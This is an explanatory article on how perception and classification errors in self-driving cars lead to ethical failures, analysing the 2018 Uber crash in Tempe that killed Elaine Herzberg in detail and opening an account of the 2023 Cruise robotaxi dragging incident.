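# How Perception and Classification Errors Turn into Ethical Failures in Autonomous Systems

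## How does a machine decide what is in front of it, and when is its mistake an ethical failure?

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions for a time without a person directing each one. Driverless cars are the best-documented kind, but delivery robots, farm machines and some weapons work in a similar way. Software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of what is nearby, and other software chooses an action based on that description. If the description leaves out a person or puts her in the wrong category, an otherwise sensible action can injure her. Engineers have mostly studied such errors as a matter of accuracy, while ethicists have mostly asked whom a machine ought to protect. Both kinds of work bear on how these errors lead to harm and when people should be held responsible for it.

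### One object, five stages

For more than two decades, most driverless cars used a modular pipeline. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this as a chain of separate subsystems for sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, where each subsystem's output is the next one's input. Suppose such a car is coming up a street at 30 mph. A woman with a pushchair stands at the kerb, and a parked van hides part of her from the sensors.

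Detection means finding that something is present at a place, whatever it is. The detector typically outputs a box with a position, a size and a confidence score, and a cut-off removes the boxes that score too low. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested how well five vision models recognise stop signs in fog and poor light, and set any probability under 0.20 to zero. If the van leaves only the woman's head and shoulders in view and her box scores 0.15, a cut-off like that removes it, and later stages have no detection of her to work on.

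Tracking links detections over time so that the software treats them as one object with a history of positions and speeds. The software gives the woman's box an identity number and looks for the same box in the next frame. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software, notes that this kind of explicit tracking makes hard, one-to-one matches. Once the software matches a new box to the woman, it discards the possibility that the box belongs to someone who was standing behind her.

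Classification assigns the detected thing to a category. Many detectors locate and classify in a single pass, but the two jobs can fail separately. A car can detect a solid object at the kerb and still misclassify it. The classifier first produces class probabilities, one number for each possible category, which add up to 1. The woman might get 0.45 for "unknown object", 0.40 for "pedestrian" and, because of the pushchair's wheels, 0.15 for "bicycle".

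Most of that information is then lost. According to Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, perception systems typically pass only the most likely class and an estimate of position and motion to forecasting. So the forecaster receives the label "unknown object" but not the 40% chance that this is a person. In later stages, her case is indistinguishable from one in which the classifier gave "unknown object" a 99% probability. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on combining camera and lidar data, likewise finds that modular interfaces often pass on only selected descriptors such as position and velocity.

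Prediction estimates where a tracked object will go next, usually over several seconds. The label matters because many forecasting programs model each class's motion differently. A model that forbids sideways movement suits a car but not a pedestrian, who can step off a kerb in any direction. Mislabelling a car as a pedestrian also causes problems. When Ivanovic and colleagues did this to another car in a leading forecasting model's input, its predicted path became much less certain, enough to cause a sudden change in the driverless car's own route.

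The planner chooses the vehicle's path and speed. If a motionless, unidentified object is beside the lane, the planner may reasonably hold 30 mph. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that planners in modular systems may be working from delayed or simplified abstractions that lack information the sensors captured. Most vehicles do not compensate for this. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) write in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* that most still operate without capturing the uncertainty in what they perceive.

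The newest cars fit this picture less well. Tesla's version 12 software, released in 2024, replaced the chain from camera to steering with a single neural network, as Nebot and Berrio Perez recount. Waymo, which runs a large robotaxi service, uses a design between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange embeddings, long lists of learned numbers that carry far more information than a label, and that also produce explicit objects and attributes for safety checks. Such a system should lose less information between stages. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate onboard layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. A fully end-to-end network has no explicit perception output, as Stratil and colleagues point out, so an investigator may struggle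 to establish how it classified the woman.

### The kinds of error and how engineers count them

The scene at the kerb can go wrong in at least six ways.

| Error | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Miss (false negative) | The software reports nothing where the woman is standing. |
| False alarm (false positive) | The car brakes for a person who is really a picture on the side of the van. |
| Wrong class | The woman goes down as a bicycle. |
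| Classification flicker | Her label changes from pedestrian to unknown to bicycle and back within a few seconds. |
| Lost track | A passing cyclist hides her for a moment, and she reappears as a new object with no history. |
| Misread event | A wheel clips the pushchair and the software logs a pothole. |

Ivanovic and colleagues found flicker in the Lyft Level 5 dataset, a public record of 1,118 hours of driving in Palo Alto, California. The most likely class changed for 2.1% of tracked objects while they were under observation. Most of the changes were between "unknown" and a known class, but some 14,500 objects switched from one known class to another. Distance does not explain all of the errors, since the software classified one pedestrian as a car while the person was right beside the vehicle, waiting to cross. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of the cases,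 because most of the wrong labels lasted too long for the vote to remove them.

Engineers measure false alarms and misses with precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's reports of a class that are right, and recall is the share of real members of that class that it finds. If there are 100 pedestrians along a route and a detector reports 90, of which 81 are real, its precision is 90% (81 of 90) and its recall is 81% (81 of 100), so it misses 19 people. If lowering the cut-off makes it report 120 pedestrians, of which 95 are real, recall rises to 95% and precision falls to 79%. The detector then misses 14 fewer people but raises 16 more false alarms. Somebody has to choose between those two settings. Vassilev and colleagues explain that false alarms can cause needless "phantom" braking, and misses can leave a car with no reaction to a real hazard.

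A single accuracy figure hides this choice. Ivanovic and colleagues also released a dataset from Tokyo, called PUP, and measured the object classifier behind it at 96.8% accuracy. Only 4.4% of the objects in PUP are pedestrians. A classifier could mislabel half the pedestrians in such a collection, get everything else right, and still score almost 98%. (The Tokyo classifier did nothing of the kind; its mistakes were mostly between lookalikes such as bicycles and motorcycles.)

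A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its labels turn out to be correct. For example, if it gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.7 on 100 occasions, about 70 of the objects should be pedestrians. If only 50 are, the classifier is overconfident. The Lyft probabilities were badly overconfident because one class nearly always had close to the full probability, even for objects whose label later changed. This limits the most natural remedy for the lost 40%, which is to pass on the full set of probabilities, since that helps only if they reflect how likely each class is.

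### When an error becomes an ethical failure

A classifier has no intentions, so any blame for the woman's injury falls on the people who set the cut-off, had the classifier pass on only one label, chose the speed or put the car on a public road. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, observes that a human driver's swerve may be instinct, whereas people wrote the software's response in advance, sometimes years before the crash. An ethical failure, in this sense, is harm or unfair risk that results from a choice people could and should have made differently. Four tests help identify such a failure.

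One consideration is whether the error was foreseeable. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, listed perceptual errors, including misclassification, among the known causes of collisions. Four years later, when a test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian whom its software had repeatedly reclassified, no developer could claim that this kind of mistake was unforeseeable. But foreseeability alone is not enough to make an error an ethical failure, because anyone can foresee that a car will someday misclassify a pedestrian.

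It matters more whether the design made the mistake dangerous. If the planner slows for any unidentified object within a step of the lane, a wrong label at the kerb does little harm. If it waits for a settled label, the car quickly runs out of time to stop. By the formula Vassilev and colleagues use, a car at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. Every further second before braking adds 13 metres.

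It also matters who bore the risk and whether they accepted it. The passenger chose the ride and benefits from it, but nobody asked the woman with the pushchair. Goodall's 2016 article gives a subtler example, from a patent for a car that moves closer to a small car when it is between that car and a large truck, presumably because hitting the small car would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, this shifts crashes from truck drivers to drivers of small cars "without anyone's consent". Pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, so a lack of consent cannot by itself determine whether a mistake is an ethical failure, but it does make it harder to justify saving money or time by putting them at risk. Legal fault cannot determine this either. Goodall's 2014 chapter holds that a car should protect even the people who cause the crash.

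The last test is whether the designers left out a safeguard with little downside, which rough arithmetic can help judge. Goodall (2016) quotes two values from the US Department of Transportation, $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. If slowing down at the kerb delays one passenger by five seconds, the lost time is worth just under two cents. At those values, slowing down is justified if it removes even a one-in-500-million chance of killing someone. This calculation leaves out the traffic behind and the risk of a rear-end collision, so the true threshold is higher, but even a much higher one could justify slowing down. Some software safeguards also have little downside. When Ivanovic and colleagues fed the full class probabilities into their forecasting model, its predictions improved where labels were doubtful, with no loss of overall accuracy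 and no added computational complexity. Smoothing out the flicker, by contrast, takes time and reduces accuracy. This test is probably the most useful for separating wrongdoing from bad luck, since it identifies what somebody should have done.

A serious objection to all of this is that if a system is safer than the people it replaces, its remaining errors are misfortunes, and delaying the system because of them lets human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. In a 2014 chapter, Goodall calls a version of this perhaps the strongest argument against research on the ethics of automated vehicles. He replies that the safety gains might leave one group worse off, that the public does not judge risks only by the number of deaths, and that the gains were still speculative.

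That last reply no longer works, because in September 2026 Waymo published results for more than 270 million driverless miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. The reply about putting one group at risk to make another safer is also weaker for this fleet, since injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. According to Quartz (2026), analysts see the data as limited because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Vassilev and colleagues add that progress is uneven across developers, so Waymo's record is not evidence that other companies' cars are safe.

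Still, a fleet's average safety record can help us decide whether to have the fleet, but not whether a particular error was negligent. A car company with an excellent safety record can leave out a very cheap precaution, just as a hospital with an excellent survival rate can be negligent towards one patient. The misfortune view is right about errors that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable price, but people have to argue case by case about which errors those are.

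### The assumption of perfect knowledge

Much of the public debate about machine ethics skips this problem by assuming that the machine has correctly identified everyone involved. The debate draws on the trolley problem, a thought experiment the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, in which someone can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. In the driverless-car version, the software has to choose between, say, hitting a child and driving into a wall.

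The largest study of this kind is the Moral Machine, an online game that gathered almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players saw a car about to crash and chose which of two groups should die. The scenarios varied age, sex, fitness and social status, among other things, and used 20 kinds of character, including doctors, executives and pregnant women. They assumed that the car identified every character and predicted every death with 100% certainty. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) call these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" but necessary to keep the project tractable. By comparison, the perception software behind the Tokyo dataset used only 11 classes, one of which was "unknown".

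That simplification is acceptable when the Moral Machine is used to study what people prefer, but it is a bigger problem when engineers use the answers to grade software. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, traces how researchers came to treat such dilemmas as benchmarks, and objects that a good score shows only agreement with average opinion. A planner could also agree with the survey on every question and still hit the woman at the kerb, because the description it received did not include a woman.

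Goodall (2016) grants that trolley cases are useful for drawing out intuitions and for testing a strategy against extremes, but adds a more realistic problem. A car must decide whether to change lanes when its software estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the blind spot is clear. Multiplying the first two figures gives a 63% chance that a person is about to be in the way, against a 2% chance that another vehicle is in the blind spot, but the right choice also depends on how bad each collision would be. *What should AI see?* (2022), a study of public views on what perception software should prioritise, discusses the objection that moral reasoning under uncertainty differs significantly from reasoning about known facts. If that is right, more trolley surveys will not help a designer decide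 how a car should respond to a 40% chance of a person. The Tempe car had this kind of problem, because there was one person in its path and its software kept changing how it classified her.

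## What did the changing classification do in the 2018 Tempe crash?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was testing its own driving software on public roads. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Street lamps lit the road, the surface was dry, and nothing stood between the car and Herzberg.

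The fullest accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents and does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software worked and gives a first version of its log. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report and gives speeds to a tenth of a mile per hour and the agency's conclusions. Uber supplied the log. Investigators found its speeds consistent with those in Volvo's recorders, but the recorders did not record classification labels, so the account of the labels relies on Uber's data.

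### The last 5.6 seconds

The software could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It labeled Herzberg a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" at different times, but never a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | First detection; the car carries on. |
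| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | She counts as a new object, with no history and no known speed. |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | New label, no history. |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Up the left through lane, beside the car | The label holds long enough to yield a path, but a wrong one. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane | Each switch discards her history. |
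| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | New label, no history. |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Up the left through lane | The software expects no conflict. |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The car plans to steer round her. |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering round her is no longer possible; a one-second hold on braking begins. |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The hold ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown. |
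| 0.02 | 39.0 | None logged | None logged | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the software. |

The car's slight slowing before the impact had nothing to do with Herzberg. It was approaching a junction where its route turned right.

The software first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and by the NTSB's account it tracked her until the crash. To predict an object's possible paths, it combined the object's earlier positions with a goal that suited its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would usually have the goal of following the lane. The software changed Herzberg's label repeatedly, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions, in effect treating her as a new object that had just appeared in the road.

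An object labelled "other" had no goal either. The software assumed that it would stay where it was, and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path. The planner had no reason to brake, because it received a stationary object off to one side when Herzberg was classified as "other", and an object travelling up the next lane when she had been classified as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to build up some history.

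The discarded positions would have helped predict the collision. Herzberg had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and 1.5 seconds before impact she was partly in the right lane, where the car was. The left lane is 13.6 feet wide, so she was walking at about 5.7 feet (1.7 metres) a second, a brisk pace. By the time she entered the left lane, the sensors had followed her across roughly ten feet of road in the same direction. Extending that path at the same pace would have put her and the car in the same place almost four seconds later.

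The changing label explains only part of the failure. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software had more than a second of history to use, yet it still predicted that she would travel up the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles than to her sideways movement, so a steady wrong label might have done as much harm as a changing one. The software never predicted that she was crossing the road. Even the final alarm, at 1.2 seconds, came from relabelling her a bicycle and predicting that she would travel along the car's own lane.

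For the same reason, smoothing the labels would probably not have saved her. A majority vote would have produced "vehicle", "other" or "bicycle", and each of those labels led to a wrong predicted path. The published log gives only the winning label at each moment, without class probabilities, so it is unclear whether "pedestrian" was ever a close second. If it was, a planner that could act on several possible labels at once might have slowed the car in time.

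### Could the software recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk?

When the NTSB released its investigators' documents in November 2019, some reporters gave a simpler explanation. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software "did not have the capability to classify an object as a pedestrian" unless the person was near a crosswalk. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, wrote that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers". If the first claim is right, the changing classification hardly mattered, because the software could not have labeled Herzberg correctly however good its sensor data was.

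The claim has some basis in the NTSB's own words. Both of its documents say, in effect, that the software never classified her as a pedestrian "because she was crossing" where there was no crosswalk. But both also explain that the software gave pedestrians away from crosswalks no explicit goal, though it could still predict their path from their observed speed if it went on detecting them as pedestrians. That provision would have been pointless if the software could not label people as pedestrians there. The NTSB is plainer in the final report's analysis, where it states that the software "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

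So IEEE Spectrum's account is probably wrong. Beene and Levin's is right about how the system reacted, but doubtful about what it recognised. Neither NTSB document explains why the classifier failed on this particular person. The unusual outline of someone walking beside a bicycle may have contributed, but that is a guess.

The distinction matters for responsibility. People expect experimental software to get some odd cases wrong, but leaving out the goal of crossing midblock was a decision about how people behave in streets, and Uber had good reason to know better. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course used motorised dummies to teach them to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks.

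### One second without braking

The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. Uber defined an emergency as any situation in which preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Braking at 7 m/s² slows a car by about 16 mph every second. The other limit is on jerk, the engineering term for how abruptly the brakes come on. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

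During the one-second hold, the software checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. If the danger remained and braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

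Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not connect those collisions to needless braking, but they give a developer some reason to fear sudden stops. The agency accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable in experimental software.

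The false-alarm argument is much weaker as a defence of the rule against braking to soften a crash. That rule took effect only after a one-second hold, in which the software checked the danger and found that it was still there. By then the car could only hit the pedestrian at nearly full speed or brake and hit her more slowly, and Uber had ruled out the second option. The operator was supposed to make up for this, but no alert sounded when the hold began. (IEEE Spectrum reported that one did, which the final report contradicts.) The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to react.

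A car at 45 mph covers 20.1 metres a second. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, so at 7 m/s² it needs 20.1² ÷ 14, or about 29 metres. At full speed the car covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, so to stop in time it had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before impact. The jerk limit lengthens the stop because the brakes build up gradually. During the build-up, the car travels 26 metres and slows by only 4.9 metres a second. Stopping from the remaining speed takes another 16 or 17 metres, for a total of about 42 metres, so braking had to start at least 2.1 seconds before impact.

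Both figures assume a steady 45 mph, a level road, no delay between the decision and the brakes, and a stop exactly at the point of impact. The car was slightly slower by the end, which moves the deadlines by less than a tenth of a second. At 2.1 seconds, the software was predicting a bicycle travelling up the next lane. By the time it detected an emergency, the car could no longer stop in time under Uber's limits.

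Braking could still have reduced the speed at which the car hit Herzberg. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her 1.2 seconds before impact and travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres a second). Full braking then, at 7 metres per second squared, would have cut the impact speed to just under 8 metres a second (√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3)). The table gives the results for several kinds of braking.

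| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated speed on reaching Herzberg |
| --- | --- |
| None beyond the slowing for the turn (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits at the time) | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ (Uber's later jerk limit) | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 or 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once (what the tyres and road allowed) | Stops about 1.5 metres short |

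These estimates leave out any brake lag, and a lag of less than a tenth of a second would use up the margin in the last row. Including the mild slowing already under way might lower the speed in the second row to nearly 30 mph. All the estimates assume that Herzberg would still have been in front of the car. Full braking would have delayed the car by about 0.4 seconds, enough time for her to walk about another 70 centimetres. The damage to the car was slightly towards the side she was heading for, so at 17 mph the car might have struck her only a glancing blow. In any case, a car at 17 mph has about a fifth of the energy it has at 39 mph.

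The second row shows that the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if Uber had removed action suppression and the rule against softening a crash but kept its jerk limit. The one-second hold has become the best-known detail of the crash, but the slow build-up of the brakes mattered at least as much. Both mattered less than the four seconds before the alarm, when moderate braking would have prevented the collision.

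### The safeguards behind the software

Uber could have caught the software's mistake in other ways. The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking system, City Safety, could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

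Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 runs, usually because slowing gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably a little generous, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. According to the specifications in the final report, City Safety handled pedestrians at car speeds of up to 43 mph and could reduce speed by at most 28 mph, which would have left this car going about 15 mph. But a reconstruction of the crash by Thatcham Research, in the UK, supports the general conclusion. Thatcham drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy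 or slowed down a great deal.

An inward-facing camera recorded the operator, Vasquez, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB found that her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no activity. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said instead, at her sentencing, that she was reading a work messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

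An attentive operator could probably have stopped the car. The NTSB estimated that she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. If she first saw Herzberg as the car came out of the bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, the agency allowed her 1.9 seconds to start braking. That seems too strict. The agency appears to have taken the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop and required braking to start that long before impact. But a car braking steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. With the grip that police measured on this road, she could have braked as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact and still stopped in time. That would have given her about 2.8 seconds to react, which is more than enough for most drivers.

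It may not be ample for someone supervising a machine. The more reliably a machine works, the less closely people watch it, which researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of this from aviation, shipping and industrial control, and its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, pointed out that Vasquez had made the same trip 73 times without trouble. The website Visual Expert argues that the agency contradicted its own analysis by concluding that she caused the crash. That criticism is partly fair, because the agency's evidence suggests that some operator would eventually have stopped watching, but streaming a show goes well beyond ordinary inattention.

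Uber also made her job harder. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log the software's mistakes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, which let it run more cars at once. A second person could also have spotted hazards, and, as the NTSB notes, their presence would have reminded the first to pay attention. Managers could have reviewed the camera footage but rarely did. When they looked into possible violations between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Uber therefore knew that phone use was a recurrent problem, yet investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed footage of Vasquez. The division had more than a thousand employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing.

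In its formal statement of probable cause, the NTSB attributes the crash to Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists as contributing factors Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it blames on an inadequate safety culture. It also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and insufficient oversight by the Arizona Department of Transportation. The statement does not mention the changing labels. The NTSB addresses them in one of its 19 separate findings, where it concludes that Uber did not adequately manage the foreseeable risk that its software would fail to classify a person crossing midblock or predict her path. In other findings, it criticises the restrictions on emergency braking, the deactivation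 of Volvo's system and the removal of the second operator.

Working emergency brakes or an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death even with the labels changing as they did. A correct prediction four seconds before impact would also have made the operator's distraction harmless. No single cause was enough to kill Herzberg, but the causes differ in how many people they put at risk. Vasquez's inattention endangered people near one car on one night, whereas every Volvo in Uber's test fleet ran the same software, so anyone who crossed midblock in front of one was relying on the operator alone. The rules about labels also turned an ordinary crossing into an emergency, which is the only reason the other safeguards were needed. Uber's design decisions therefore seem a more serious ethical failure than the operator's lapse, although the lapse was the most direct cause.

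### Herzberg's part and the courts

Herzberg took a risk by crossing outside a crosswalk. Arizona law required her to yield to vehicles there, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet to the north. The car and its headlights would have been visible to her when the software first detected her. Her blood tested positive for methamphetamine at a level that, according to the NTSB, strongly indicates impairment, and the agency concluded that drug use had possibly affected her perception and judgment. It could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down.

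Others had made the crossing more inviting than it should have been by laying bricks on the median in a pattern that looked like a footpath. The city replaced them with rocks after the crash. Arizona law required drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian on any roadway, whether or not the person should be there. Uber never argued for giving less weight to the safety of people who break traffic rules, but its software had much the same effect. It did less to anticipate people crossing where drivers do not expect anyone, although they were the people who most needed to be anticipated.

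Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days. Fortune (2018) observed that this removed the chance that a civil court would set a precedent on who is liable when an autonomous car kills someone. In March 2019 Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Sullivan Polk, who was handling the case for Maricopa County, announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further reasons. She recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019).

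Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR, the prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that the crash was inevitable and that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee.

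The only person convicted of a crime over the crash had no say in the software, the braking limits or the staffing. The conviction may be a correct application of criminal law, which requires an identifiable offence and proof of guilt, but it doesn't reliably show who could most easily have prevented the death. Civil courts can't use the NTSB's findings to answer that question either, because federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits over damages.

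### What Uber changed, and what its simulation can show

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the rules that had failed. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and used them in every prediction. The software could also predict that a pedestrian would cross midblock. Uber removed action suppression in stages and allowed emergency braking even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cut the time to reach full braking from 1.4 seconds to 0.35.

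Uber now kept Volvo's emergency braking on. To do this, it moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on how to decide which braking command takes priority. The obstacles were real, but Uber solved them within nine months. It also went back to having two people in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

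The NTSB asked what difference the technical changes would have made in Tempe, and Uber ran a simulation using a September 2018 version of its software. According to the company, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was 88 metres away. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. From there the car would have needed an average deceleration of about 2.6 m/s² to stop, a little over a third of the old limit. With that much warning, neither the jerk limit nor the one-second hold would have affected the braking.

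A simulation like this can show that a problem was in the software. If the new program had the same sensor readings as the old one and recognised Herzberg at 88 metres, the sensors had gathered enough information to save her. It is slightly uncertain whether Uber's test used the same readings. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation of the sensor data from the crash, while its final report describes a simulation of the circumstances, including the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. A replay of the original readings would be stronger evidence, because a reconstructed scene can be cleaner than what the sensors recorded.

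Uber's engineers knew which case the software had to pass and had spent months studying why the old version failed it, so even a faithful replay is weak evidence of how the software would handle a person in a wheelchair or two people carrying a sofa. The September version also combined all the technical fixes with other changes, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history, the new crossing goal or a better classifier. Since the new software labelled Herzberg correctly from 4.5 seconds out, it may never have had to handle changing labels. A more informative test would have run the old classifier with its changing labels and altered only the rule about history.

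A replay of one crash also can't show how often the new software brakes unnecessarily. That matters because Uber had introduced action suppression, which it later removed, to avoid needless hard braking. The company told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but its evidence came from driving at up to 25 mph, and the crash happened at 39 mph.

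## Why did a Cruise robotaxi drag a woman it had just struck?

The Cruise robotaxi that ran over a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 had correctly identified her as a pedestrian more than half a minute earlier, whereas Uber's software never recognised Elaine Herzberg as one. The robotaxi tracked the woman as she waited at a corner and walked across its lane, but it still hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

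Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), had run driverless taxis in San Francisco since 2021. After the crash, it hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides, but blacked out much of Exponent's. Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise hid even the number of cameras on the car. *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (SFMTA, 2024) calls both reports inaccurate and incomplete, but does not dispute any particular step in the crash sequence.

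Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote two independent analyses based on the same reports. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) merges the reports' scattered timings into one sequence. The shorter *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) warns that a law firm paid by Cruise would probably frame events in the company's favour, but accepts the basic facts.

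### From the crosswalk to the final stop

At about 9:29 p.m. the empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both set off. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled.

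| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk. |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane. |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The robotaxi's software drops her track. |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead. |
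| −0.3 | About 19 | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time. |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | It commands the car to brake and steer right. |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her, and the software registers a side collision. |
| 0.23 | Slowing | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 | It moves off and drags her about 20 feet (6 metres). |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, with a rear wheel on her legs. |

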